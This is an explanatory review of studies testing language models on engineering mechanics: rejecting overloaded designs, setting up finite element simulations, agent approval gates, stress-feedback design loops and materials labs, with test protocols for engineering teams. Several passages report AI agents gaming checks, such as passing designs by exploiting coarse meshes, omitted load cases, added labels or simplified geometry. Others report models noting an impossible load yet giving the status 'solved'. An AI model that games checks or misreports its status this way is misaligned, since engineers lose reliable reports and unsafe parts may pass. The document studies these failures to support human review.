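In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution. In the other, a single changed value or assumption made the problem impossible, for example by setting the load above the collapse load. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt included no warning that some problems might be flawed. Models of similar solving skill differed widely in how many impossible problems they rejected. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

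A model might miss an impossible load because it cannot calculate the limit precisely enough. The same researchers tested this explanation in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, with 12 models and 4,860 calls. They set each load or speed at a known percentage above or below the limit, and asked the models for the limit in separate questions.

One family of problems concerned a steel beam across three supports, the middle one of which sinks slightly before loading. The other concerned a ring-shaped turbine disk, which bursts at the speed where all of it has yielded. For inner radius a, outer radius b, density ρ, yield strength Y and a pull σ from the blades at the operating speed ω₀, the bursting speed ω satisfies

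ω² = Y(1 − a/b) / [ρ(b² − a³/b)/3 + σ/ω₀²]

One of the steel disks has radii of 99 and 170 mm and a yield strength of 1,000 MPa, and its limit under the formula is 20,881 revolutions a minute. The problem was to find the state of the disk at 21,090 revolutions a minute, which is 1% above that limit.

The researchers required two methods to agree on every limit. To find the collapse load of the 6 m beam, for example, suppose each half tilts by a small angle θ, so that the load sinks by 3θ metres and the hinge turns by 2θ. Setting the work of the load, 3θP, equal to the work absorbed by the hinge, 2θ × 137.5, gives 91.7 kN. This method can't underestimate the limit, because any assumed pattern of hinges gives a load at or above the true value. The second method finds a set of moments that balances the load without exceeding the plastic moment, which always gives a load at or below the true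 value. It also gives 91.7 kN here, so that limit is exact. Over 132 beams, the researchers' two programs differed by at most four parts in 10¹⁵. For the disks, they compared the formula with a numerical search.

### Correct limits and accepted designs

The main comparison used 20 beams loaded 0.3 to 30% beyond collapse and 18 disks spun 0.3 to 6% beyond bursting speed. It also included an equal number of valid problems, set the same distances below those limits. A model counted as rejecting a problem if it reported "cannot solve" or withheld a required value. Rejecting a valid problem counted as a false alarm. The last column shows how many of ten separate limit calculations were precise enough to tell which side of the limit the load was on.

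| Model | Overloaded beams rejected (of 20) | Overloaded disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems solved (of 38) | False alarms (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
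| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

The first three models also handled a finer set of problems, some as close as 0.01% to the limit. Over both sets, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and Astra rejected 69, and none of them rejected a solvable problem. An engineer who uses one of these models on similar problems has good reason to expect it to reject an impossible one.

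Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted most of the overloaded beams even though they could calculate the limit when asked for it separately. For each model and type of problem, the median error in the limit was at most 0.014%. Of the 12 beams loaded at least 3% beyond collapse, Opus 5 rejected one, Opus 4.8 none and Gemini 3.8 Flash two. The separate questions don't show what a model calculated while answering the full problem, but imprecision alone cannot explain why the models accepted these beams.

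Two rows of the table need careful reading. Gemini 4 Argon failed to reject 17 overloaded beams, but on 15 of them it returned no answer, mostly because it ran out of time. The study counts these as misses, although a missing answer doesn't put a false number into the next step of a design. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the 20 overloaded beams, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 valid ones. A model that answered "cannot solve" to every beam would score 20 out of 20 on the overloaded ones.

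Arithmetic was not the main weakness of older models either. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 101 design tasks from nine engineering fields and graded the designs with simulations and other programs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34%, and with feedback over ten rounds it reached nearly 60% on a subset of 71 tasks. These scores are now out of date. When the researchers labelled three models' errors by hand, gaps in engineering knowledge and broken constraints together made up roughly 55 to 67% of them, and faulty computation at most 9%. Every task had a known solution, however, so a broken constraint was a fault in the model's own design. A model might respect every constraint in its own designs and still accept an impossible load that someone else specifies.

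### Replies that note the violation and report "solved"

Opus 5 received a beam problem with a load of 2.211 times the reference load, although the beam collapses at 1.701 times. Its reply included a note that the load was beyond collapse, but still gave the bending moment that would remain after loading to the point of collapse and ended with the status "solved". For the 6 m beam, this would be like reporting the 37.5 MPa stress left after a load of 91.7 kN as the answer for 110 kN.

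A text-matching program sorted 74 such accepted answers from the two older Opus models and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 27, all from the Opus models, the text stated the violation or included a limit below the stated load. Another 29 matched a different problem that did have a solution, such as one with a stronger beam at the middle support. The other 18 showed no sign of a check. A second language model gave the same label as the program for 83 of 94 sampled replies, but no person checked the labels, so the exact split is uncertain.

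The earlier study by Yang and Wang found the same behaviour in other kinds of problem. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 of 90 impossible problems, and in 11 of the 12 replies the model noted the flaw, answered a corrected problem and reported "solved". Eight of those replies concerned a beam on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down. By calculation, the left end rises 3.49 mm, but a gauge reading in the problem put it 2.84 mm down. The models set the reading aside, which an engineer might also do with a faulty gauge. But five of the 11 replies mentioned the change only in the prose, where a person reading the whole reply can catch it but a program that reads only the status and the numbers cannot.

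A test of Opus 5 did not support one possible explanation for why models fail to reject overloaded beams, which is that rejecting the problem means discarding valid answers. Each beam problem had four questions and a single status. Three of the questions, such as the load at which the first hinge forms, have valid answers whatever load the problem states, and a model that reports "cannot solve" gives up all three. If this discouraged rejection, models should reject more often when there are fewer valid answers to discard. The researchers asked Opus 5 about 40 new beams with zero, one or three valid questions beside the impossible one. Contrary to the prediction, it rejected only 14 of 20 overloaded beams when the impossible question was the only one, but 18 of 20 when there were also three valid questions.

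### Asking only whether the design can carry the load

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* got its clearest result by asking a shorter question about 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them overloaded. The prompt kept the description of each part but asked only whether it could reach the stated load or speed without collapsing or bursting. Separate calls asked for the full set of answers. Opus 5 received all 80 designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash received only the beams.

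When asked only whether a design was feasible, yes or no, Opus 5 rejected all 40 overloaded designs and Gemini rejected all 20 it was given. Neither rejected a feasible design. When asked for full answers on the same overloaded designs, and told to decline if any quantity had no valid value, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 and Gemini accepted 6 of the 20. The difference was largest near the limit. Opus 5 rejected all ten beams that were only 0.03% or 0.1% beyond collapse when asked about feasibility alone, but none of them when asked for full answers.

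GPT-6 Luna, which received the disks, rejected 14 of the 20 overloaded disks and none of the valid ones when asked the yes-or-no question. In its full answers, it had wrongly rejected 10 to 13 of the 20 valid disks, depending on the format. The yes-or-no question therefore helped it both reject overloaded disks and accept valid ones, although it still missed six overloaded disks.

These samples are small. By the calculation in the previous section, a model that correctly rejects 40 out of 40 designs could still have a miss rate of up to 7%, and one that rejects 20 out of 20 could have a miss rate of up to 14%.

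The researchers also gave the models a sheet with the correct limit and a sentence stating whether the stated load was above or below it. With this sheet, models rejected 159 of 160 overloaded designs in full answers. This shows that they can act on a comparison when they have one, but they may have just followed the word "above".

### Changes to the full request

Several changes to the full request made Opus 5 reject more of the original problems, and none caused a false alarm. The table gives its rejections before and after each change.

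| Change | Overloaded beams rejected (of 20) | Overloaded disks rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Decline "if any requested quantity has no valid value" | 3 → 10 | 13 → 17 |
| A separate status for each answer | 3 → 14 | 13 → 17 |
| One point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one, zero for declining | 1 → 7 | 9 → 18 |
| A tool that runs Python code | 1 → 0 | 9 → 10 |
| Unstated assumptions spelled out | 0 → 5 | Not tested |

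None of these remedies is dependable. On the new designs, asking for a separate status for each answer got four more beams right than the reworded rule, but three fewer disks. The points system should make a model answer only when it is more than 90% sure, because the expected score, p − 9(1 − p), is positive only when the chance p of being right exceeds 0.9. But it led Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 valid beams, up from none. With the Python tool, Opus 5 still accepted an overloaded design in 28 replies, and in 22 of them its own code had printed a limit below the stated load. Better calculation does not help unless the model or a separate check compares that limit with the load.

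The earlier study replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the defect. Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 out of 30, and Opus 4.8's rose from 9 to 30. However, Opus 4.8 then solved 19 of the 30 valid problems, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29.

The starting figures in the table also differ, although the beams and the ordinary prompt were the same each time. Opus 5 rejected 1, 3 and 0 of the 20 beams on different days. In the earlier study, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth run about a day after the first round of tests. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much without any change. Either way, one good run is not enough to approve a model.

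### Ambiguous supports and rounded numbers

Some of the accepted beams were less clearly impossible than the researchers intended. Two beam sections of different strength meet at the middle support. In standard theory, the hinge forms in the weaker section, but the original problems did not include this rule. If a model assumes the hinge forms in the stronger section, 14 of the 20 overloaded beams become solvable. The other six are impossible under either assumption, so they are the fairest test. Fable 5.1 and the first three models in the main table rejected all six. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one, and Opus 4.8 rejected none. When the researchers stated the rule and declared all data exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 beams, and in 13 of those replies it stated that the load was impossible.

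Rounding can determine whether a slightly overloaded design is feasible. If the 6 m span of the simple beam is correct only to the nearest 10 cm, the collapse load could be anywhere between 90.9 and 92.4 kN, so a load of 92 kN may or may not be too much. In the study, every original beam at 3% or less beyond collapse could become feasible within the rounding of its data, while those at 10% or more stayed impossible in every combination of rounded values tried. A model that accepts a load 0.3% over the limit may be treating it as equal to the limit, which is reasonable with measured data, but rounding does not explain accepting a load 30% over.

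Each of the two families has a single limit, given by one number. Real parts can also buckle, crack or wear out, and the study does not show how often a model would detect these failures. A team therefore needs results for its own kind of part.

### A test for one model and one prompt

A team can build such a test in a few days if it has a type of part whose limit a program can calculate.

1. Calculate the limit for each design by two independent methods, and discard any design on which they disagree.
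2. Make 60 overloaded and 60 sound designs, with loads 10% and 30% above and below the limit. State every assumption that could move the limit. Smaller overloads belong in a separate set that declares its data exact.
3. Give both groups the same range of loads, so that a large number alone does not reveal the answer. A load of 110 kN overloads the 6 m beam with a plastic moment of 137.5 kN·m, but is 10% below the limit if the plastic moment is 183 kN·m.
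4. Use the model, prompt, tools and answer format that the team will use in practice. Add no warning about impossible designs unless the working prompt has one.
5. In fresh conversations, ask for the full answer and, separately, whether the part can carry the load. For about 20 designs, also ask for the limit alone.
6. Have a program count rejections, false alarms, correct solutions and missing answers. Then read every reply that accepted an overloaded design.

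For the simple beam, the feasibility question would be:

> A steel beam 6 m long rests on a support at each end. Its plastic moment is exactly 137.5 kN·m and its own weight is negligible. Can it carry a load of 110 kN at its centre without plastic collapse? Answer yes or no.

The test takes about 260 calls, or under six hours at 79 seconds per call, the median for Opus 5.5 in the study. If the model rejects all 60 overloaded designs, its miss rate on such designs is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it accepts all 60 sound designs, the same limit applies to its false-alarm rate. The team should decide which results it will accept before making the first call.

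The combination of results indicates what to change:

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are wrong | The model cannot do the mechanics | Let a conventional program calculate the limit |
| The limits are right, but the yes-or-no answers are wrong | The model does not compare the limit with the load reliably | Let a program compare the two numbers |
| The yes-or-no answers are right, but full answers accept overloads | The full request hides the judgement | Ask about feasibility first, and stop on "no" |
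| The text mentions an overload, but the status is "solved" | The software reads only the status | Stop on the yes-or-no answer or a program's comparison |
| The model rejects many sound designs | It declines too readily | Ignore its rejection count and change the prompt or the model |

If a program can calculate the limit for every part the team designs, the team should also use that program to make the comparison in daily work. A feasibility question is most useful where no such program exists. Nobody can directly measure the model's miss rate on those parts, so the team has to assume that the model's skill on the tested parts carries over.

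The feasibility question can also stop sound requests. For Opus 5, the upper bounds are 7% of overloads missed and 7% of sound requests stopped. If 20 of 1,000 requests contained an overload, at most one or two overloads would get through, and up to about 70 sound requests would go to an engineer unnecessarily. That is a modest amount of extra review for high-stress parts, but a team that wants tighter bounds needs more test designs.

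Most overloaded designs in practice are physically possible but unsafe. With a required factor of safety of 1.5 against collapse, the 6 m beam may carry only 61.1 kN. At 75 kN it would still stand and its stresses can be calculated, so "cannot solve" would be the wrong reply. The model should give the stresses and report that the design does not meet the required factor of safety. Neither study tested this case. Wilke's agents faced it with their bracket and gave the design a "conditional" pass. A team can test for this error by adding 60 designs loaded between the permitted load and the collapse load and counting how often the model calls them acceptable.

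The team should include the sound designs whenever it repeats the test after changing the model, the prompt or the answer format. A new format that helps the model reject more overloaded designs may also make it worse at ordinary problems.

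## Checking simulations that a model sets up or runs

A short formula gives the collapse load of a simple beam, but most parts have holes, bends and uneven loads, so engineers find their stresses by finite element analysis. A language model can now write the input file for this analysis and start the run. The solver does not correct wrong inputs, so an engineer has to check the file and the results against independent information.

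### From a description to a stress

An agent that analyses a bracket draws the geometry, assigns the material, fixes the supports, applies the loads, divides the part into a mesh of small elements, runs the solver and interprets the output. The solver calculates how stiff each element is and combines the elements into one system of equations,

K u = F

where F holds the forces, u the unknown displacements and K the stiffness of the whole part. It solves for u, then calculates the stresses from how far each element has stretched. Each step has its own typical error.

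| Step | Typical error | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Wrong thickness or missing hole | Weigh the real part and compare it with the model's mass |
| Material | Stiffness in the wrong unit | Check the units, then estimate the deflection by hand |
| Supports | A face held rigid that can really move | Rerun with stiffer and looser supports |
| Loads | Right force in the wrong place | Compare the support forces and moments with the intended load |
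| Mesh | Elements too large where stress changes quickly | Halve the element size twice |
| Solution | A linear analysis of metal that would yield | Compare the stress with the yield strength |
| Interpretation | The wrong stress compared with the limit | Estimate the stress at the same place by hand |

The bracket that Wilke analysed from a photograph illustrates most of these. The agents' model of it had a mass of 118 g, while the real bracket weighs 170 g. Weighing the real bracket on a kitchen scale would have exposed the errors in length and thickness before any simulation ran.

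CalculiX, the solver in that study, has no built-in units. In newtons and millimetres, the stiffness of steel (its Young's modulus) is about 200,000 MPa. If an agent takes the figure from "200 GPa" and enters 200 without converting it, the deflection comes out 1,000 times too large, but the stress under a given force does not change. Similarly, in Wilke's runs, lowering the modulus by 5% raised the deflection from 10.77 to 11.34 mm and left the peak stress at 1,651 MPa. A check on stress alone would miss the unit error. The beam formula gives a deflection of 7.5 mm, which is close enough to the simulated 10.77 mm to rule out an error of a factor of 1,000.

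The supports must provide a total reaction force of 200 N and, if the load is spread along the arm, resist a moment of 12,500 N·mm about the bend. If the agent had put the whole load at the tip, the moment would be 25,000 N·mm, but the forces would still balance, so comparing only the forces would not reveal the mistake.

Changing the supports had a large effect on the peak stress. It was 1,651 MPa with the three screw holes fixed, 799 MPa with the whole back face held rigid, and 2,024 MPa with the two lower holes free to slide vertically. An agent had labelled the rigid back face as the cautious choice for strength, yet that version gave the lowest peak. None of the three versions modelled the screws pulling out of a plasterboard wall, which is a likely way for a shelf to fall.

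The solver also modeled the steel as never yielding. With the assumed yield strength of 200 MPa, the arm's plastic moment is about 7,800 N·mm, so a spread load of 125 N would fold the arm. The solver still returned a deflection for 200 N. The calculated stress of 480 MPa is far above the yield strength, which shows that the design fails and that the analysis no longer describes the real bracket.

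Interpretation can go wrong even when the numbers are right. The agents reported a factor of safety of 0.42, based on the hand-calculated bending stress at the bend, 480 MPa. Dividing the yield strength by the highest stress anywhere, 1,651 MPa, gives 0.12. For the 5 mm redesign, the agents used a simulated local stress of 157 MPa. Wilke reports that the local stress fell by a factor of 3.07. This equals 480 divided by 156.6, so the comparison seems to mix a hand-calculated value with a simulated one. In the bending formula, doubling the thickness divides the stress by four.

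### Refining the mesh

Suppose the highest calculated stress in a rounded bend is 176 MPa with 2 mm elements, 200 MPa with 1 mm elements and 212 MPa with 0.5 mm elements. The limit is 220 MPa. The stress from the finest mesh is below the limit, but the calculated stress is still rising as the elements get smaller.

The usual assumption is that the error shrinks as a power of the element size h:

σ(h) = σ₀ + C × hᵖ

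Here σ₀ is the stress that infinitely small elements would give, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. Each halving of h divides the error by 2ᵖ, and so it also divides the change from one mesh to the next by 2ᵖ:

2ᵖ = (200 − 176) / (212 − 200) = 2, so p = 1

σ₀ = 212 + (212 − 200) / (2ᵖ − 1) = 224 MPa

The extrapolated stress is over the limit, so the part fails. This calculation is known as Richardson extrapolation.

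A rule that only limits the change in stress between meshes could still pass this part. The next halving should give 218 MPa, a change of 2.8%, which would satisfy the 5% rule from Tan's wing-spar analysis and stay below the 220 MPa limit. The stress would exceed the limit only after one more halving, at 221 MPa. An acceptance rule for a part this close to its limit should therefore apply to the extrapolated stress.

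Three results always determine the formula's three unknowns, so getting an answer does not show that the formula applies. The engineer can test it with a fourth mesh, and a result close to 218 MPa is good reason to trust the figure of 224 MPa. Halving the element size throughout a solid part multiplies the number of elements by eight, so the fourth mesh would have 512 times as many as the first. Engineers usually refine only the region around the high stress. Wilke's agents did this, with 0.5 mm elements at the bend and 3 mm elements elsewhere.

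### Stress at a sharp inner corner

Refining the mesh does not make the calculated peak stress converge at a perfectly sharp inner corner, because the stress there is infinite in elastic theory. Near a right-angled corner, stress varies roughly as the distance from the corner to the power −0.46, so each halving of the element size raises the calculated peak by about 37%.

| Element size | Rounded bend | Sharp corner |
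|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 176 MPa | 176 MPa |
| 1 mm | 200 MPa | 241 MPa |
| 0.5 mm | 212 MPa | 331 MPa |
| 0.25 mm | 218 MPa | 454 MPa |
| Extrapolated | 224 MPa | None |

The changes shrink at the bend and grow at the corner. The peak that an agent reports at a sharp corner depends mostly on the element size it chose, so the agent can make the design pass by choosing larger elements.

Real corners have a radius. If the engineer measures it and the simulation includes it, the calculated stress settles to a steady value as the mesh becomes finer. If the radius is unknown, the engineer can use the stress some distance away to confirm the general load on the part, but not to determine the stress at the corner. The engineer cannot ignore the corner, because fatigue cracks often start there.

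Rigid supports can cause the same problem. In Wilke's run, the peak stress at a fixed screw hole rose from 1,166 MPa on the coarse mesh to 1,651 MPa on the fine one, while the deflection changed by only 2.7%. The agents treated the peak as an artefact of the support and left it out of the strength check. That was reasonable, but results from two meshes cannot show whether the stress was converging slowly or not at all. A third mesh would have shown whether the changes were shrinking.

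### Approval gates run by agents

Wilke's April 2026 study had four approval gates between the photograph and the report. Each gate could reject the work, pass it with a warning or pass it outright. Only a rejection sent the work back to an earlier agent, and after five rounds the problem would go to a person.

| Gate | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh review | The mesh with the photograph | Pass |
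| Mesh convergence | The fine mesh with a coarse one | Conditional pass |
| Hand-calculated bounds | Simulated stress and deflection with the expected range | Conditional pass |
| Design code | Stress and deflection with their limits | Fail |

The last result was correct, since the bracket had a factor of safety of 0.42 and bent more than four times as far as allowed. The earlier checks were less convincing. The mesh reviewer counted all six holes as correctly placed, but one was 25 mm from the edge in the model and 12.5 mm from the edge in the real bracket. The reviewer had only the same photograph to check against, so it could confirm that the mesh matched the estimate but not that the estimate was right.

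The convergence gate had a 2% threshold for the change in deflection, but it passed a change of 2.7% with a warning. The run with the load at the tip gave a deflection of 33.75 mm, outside the expected range of 3 to 25 mm. A program that compared these numbers with their limits would have stopped the work both times. Wilke acknowledges that the gates rely on language models and therefore need checking too. The agents also shared one model, so a reviewer agent may repeat the error it should catch.

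An engineer saw the warnings only with the finished report. By then, seven simulations and a redesign had relied on one guess about the load. The 5 mm redesign passed conditionally with the load spread along the arm but failed with the load at the tip. In the second case, the bending formula gives a stress of 240 MPa, which exceeds the assumed yield strength.

### What models can code and model correctly

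An agent can call an established solver or write its own finite element code. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models from 2025 write such code. The 33 tasks come from a first graduate course, and a program compared each answer with a reference. Given the same request five times for each task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct code every time for 26 tasks, only some of the time for four, and never for three.

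No model solved the remaining three tasks, all related to buckling. These tasks require a matrix that describes how a compressive force makes a beam easier to bend. When the prompt supplied that matrix and the other helper functions, the three leading models correctly assembled the whole buckling analysis in all five attempts.

The models also wrote tests for the code. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected every deliberately faulty version. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at 73.8%, but every model's rate was close to zero on the hardest buckling tasks. One of the faulty programs swapped a beam's stiffness in its two bending directions. For a flat bar 25 mm wide and 2.5 mm thick, that swap changes the deflection by a factor of 100, so a bracket that should bend 7.5 mm would appear to bend 0.075 mm, an error that a hand estimate would catch.

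Newer models probably do better, but an established solver is still the safer choice for a high-stress part. The tests should not come only from the model that wrote the code. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues list several standard checks, including force balance and the patch test, which checks that a small group of irregular elements has uniform stress under a uniform stretch.

Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, tested language models on writing input for an existing simulation program. Their benchmark has 84 tasks on machines such as pendulums, vehicles and wind turbines. Software compared each generated simulation model with an expert's version, including the connections, masses, stiffnesses and resulting motion. On machines with rigid parts, the stronger of two proprietary language models succeeded in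 91.4% of cases and the best of 32 open ones in 86.0%. Machines with flexible parts, which also need exact geometry and a mesh, were considerably harder.

Even at 91.4%, about one simulation model in 12 is wrong. The tasks also supplied much of what an engineer normally has to decide. Each description gave the dimensions and connections, and the software copied the solver settings from the expert's version. If a language model chose an unnecessarily fine mesh, the software replaced it without a penalty. The score therefore measures how faithfully a language model translates a complete description, not whether it would choose the right supports for a bracket or judge the bracket's stress correctly.

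### Feeding stress results back into the design

Two systems from May 2026 use simulation to improve a design as well as check it. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, one agent plans a part, another writes the CAD program, a third inspects the shape and a fourth runs the stress analysis. If the factor of safety is below 2 or above 5, the agents revise the part, for up to ten rounds. They can read the analysis results but cannot change them.

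With stress feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) ended within the range, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) with feedback only on appearance. Of the 21 designs that missed the range without stress feedback, 17 were stronger than necessary and 4 were too weak, so stress feedback often helped by removing excess material. Even with stress feedback, a quarter of the designs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a safety factor below 2.

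Every part used the same aluminium alloy and a single set of steady loads, so a design within the range could still fail through fatigue or heat. Conventional topology optimisation, which solves the same kind of problem, took 18.6 seconds on average. One round with the agents took 28.7 seconds, and a valid design took 2.5 to 6 rounds on average, depending on the model. However, the agents produce a CAD model that an engineer can edit directly.

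The other system, in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, was tested on harder tasks. One of the 50 briefs is for a tubular off-road vehicle frame that must survive impacts and a rollover, with separate limits on tube size, stress, deflection and buckling. In the main test, none of the 400 first attempts by GPT and Claude models met every requirement. After one round of stress feedback, one of 400 did, although the share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points on average.

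In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts and spent 68 minutes on each brief. It met every requirement in 9 of 50 cases, and the average share of requirements met rose from 38.8% to 60.5%. Scores jumped after the second attempt, when the agent began to receive a review of images of its design, and again after the sixth, when the reports began to include the size of each failure and the load or region responsible. No separate run tested the effect of the fuller reports alone, but they give an agent more information than a report that only says "fail".

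These models are no longer the newest, so the rates may have improved. The gap between the two systems also has an arithmetical cause. If a design has an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements, it has only a 26% chance of meeting all six. The average score can therefore be high even when few designs are usable.

### Designs that satisfy the rule but not the need

An agent that revises a design until the listed checks pass can exploit whatever the rule leaves out. Suppose it has to make the arm of Wilke's bracket as light as possible, keeping the stress at or below 133 MPa under a spread load of 200 N. Turning the flat bar on its edge makes it 25 mm deep, which is very efficient for a downward load. The width can then shrink to 0.9 mm:

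stress = 12,500 / (0.9 × 25² / 6) = 133 MPa

The arm now has 36% of its original weight and meets the rule exactly. But a sideways push of 3.6 N at the tip, roughly the weight of a full drinks can, bends it in its weak direction and raises the stress to 133 MPa. The simulation contains no error, but its loads do not include someone bumping into the shelf.

A coarse mesh can create the same kind of loophole. The 2 mm mesh in the earlier example gave a stress of 176 MPa instead of 224 MPa, which is 21% too low. An agent that compares many shapes on such a mesh will tend to select those whose stress the mesh underestimates most. The apparent improvement may then shrink in a more accurate simulation. In the stent study by Starostina and colleagues, a 25% improvement fell to 14% in a more detailed analysis, though differences in the simulated deployment may also explain part of the drop.

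The nine successful designs in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* show that a pass can depend on how a part is described as well as on its shape. Three passed mainly because the agent added labels or mass data that the checking program needed. A spacecraft panel kept almost the same outline, but its mass fell from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre when the agent replaced the solid material with a lightweight equivalent of a sandwich panel. A launcher passed after the agent replaced its detailed geometry with a simpler one-piece body.

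The paper describes these changes as repairs, and they may well be legitimate, since real spacecraft panels are often sandwich structures. But the simulation shows only that the simplified version meets the requirements. An engineer still has to confirm that someone can build a panel with the assumed density and stiffness, and that the launcher works with its details restored.

The agents in that system also named the surfaces where the supports and loads act. Spreading a load over a larger surface can lower the local stress without strengthening the part. For a high-stress part, the engineer should fix the load areas, supports, material values and mesh rule beforehand, and let the agent change only the shape. If the agent needs to change anything else, a person should approve the change before the next run.

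The engineer can also keep some load cases out of the feedback and run them only on the finished design. For the bracket, these could include a load at the tip, an upward pull and a sideways push. If the design fails one, the engineer adds that case to the rule and needs a new case for the next final check. On the 0.9 mm arm, a sideways push of 10 N at the tip gives a stress of 370 MPa, nearly twice the assumed yield strength.

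## Supervising agents that choose and run experiments

A simulation cannot supply a property that nobody has measured, so somebody has to make the material and test it. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines do most of the work, in a repeating loop:

1. **Propose.** The software picks the next recipe, such as a temperature and time for hardening an aluminium alloy.
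2. **Make.** Automated equipment prepares the sample.
3. **Measure.** Instruments test it.
4. **Update.** The software adds the result to its data and recalculates which untried recipes look promising.

Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, ran such a loop in Polybot, a laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Polybot coated thin films of a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. It could vary the concentration of the solution, the temperature, the coating speed and the width of grooves in the surface below, which gave 4,320 possible recipes. The researchers started with 21 recipes spread across that range. A statistical model then predicted the result of each untried recipe, with an uncertainty, and an algorithm picked the one with the highest expected improvement:

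expected improvement = (m − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − best) / s

m is the predicted result, s is its standard deviation, and "best" is the highest result so far. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

Suppose the strongest alloy sample so far reached 500 MPa. One recipe has a predicted strength of 505 ± 5 MPa and another 490 ± 40 MPa. Their expected improvements are 5.4 and 11.5 MPa, so the algorithm tries the second, although its predicted strength is lower. A supervisor should not take a poor result after such a choice as evidence that the algorithm has failed, because testing uncertain recipes provides the most information.

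### The optimiser and the language model

The algorithm in this example, which is not a language model, can choose only from the recipes that people gave it, and an engineer can repeat its calculation to see why it chose one. A language model may have a wider role in the same laboratory. It can turn a request into a plan, write instrument commands or interpret a measurement, and in some systems it also picks the next experiment.

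The log should show whether the optimiser or the language model made each choice, because they fail differently. An optimiser chooses badly when its search range excludes the good recipes or its data are faulty. A language model can also misread the request, send a command nobody asked for, or supply a number from memory that belongs to another alloy.

### Predicting results for a particular alloy

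Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories*, tested 11 current models on the reasoning that such a laboratory needs. The main part of their benchmark, MatScope, has 200 tasks, mostly on aluminium alloys and high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar amounts. Working without tools, the models earned 59 to 69% of the available marks on average but completed only 13.5 to 19.0% of the tasks. Completing a task is a demanding standard because a task contains five or six answers on average.

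The marks depended heavily on the kind of answer.

| What the model had to do | Size of the test | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate from supplied values | 49 answers | 92–99% |
| Predict a number for a stated alloy and treatment | 476 answers | 23–31% |
| Compare quantities between materials or treatments | 25 tasks | 40–53% |
| Choose a material or route that meets several limits | 27 tasks | 49–63% |
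| Judge what the evidence can support | 9 tasks | 72–93% |

Across 75 of the predicted quantities, the models' typical errors ranged from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 2.1. GPT-6 Astra was wrong by a factor of ten or more on 26 of its predictions. In one task, the models had to estimate how much of a cold-rolled alloy had formed new, softer grains after five minutes at 750 °C. The measured share was 57.8%. Astra answered 50%, Claude Fable 5.1 80% and GPT-6 Sol 25%, although all three correctly recognised that the alloy's crystal structure had changed almost completely. A good explanation of what happens in a furnace is therefore weak evidence that the number given with it is right.

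The numbers also changed when the researchers repeated a question. They asked for 19 quantities three times each. Astra's three answers stayed within the error allowed for full marks on only seven of the quantities, and Claude Opus 5.5's did so on four.

Access to the literature helped little. On 20 tasks that Astra and Fable had failed, running them in an agent with search and calculation tools raised Astra's score by 1.6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance, and Fable's by 4.2. Neither model completed any of the tasks. In one case, Fable found the correct strength of an alloy after hardening, 386 MPa, but compared it with 320 MPa instead of the alloy's strength before hardening, 299 MPa. This made hardening appear to increase the alloy's strength by 21% instead of 29%.

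The part of the benchmark closest to a self-driving laboratory follows 20 research projects. A model forecasts all the results, then sees the measurements one by one and revises its remaining forecasts. Across 48 numerical results, Astra's score rose from 32.0% to 37.5% and Fable's from 21.4% to 37.7%, but new evidence made 9 of Astra's forecasts and 14 of Fable's worse. For one printed aluminium alloy, Astra first predicted a tensile strength of 445 MPa, moved to 435 and then 430 as measurements arrived, and returned to 445 after the next one. The measured value was 431.3 MPa. The final error is only 3%, but a laboratory that had skipped the tensile test because the forecast was converging would have relied on a value that the next measurement would change.

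### Operating the instruments

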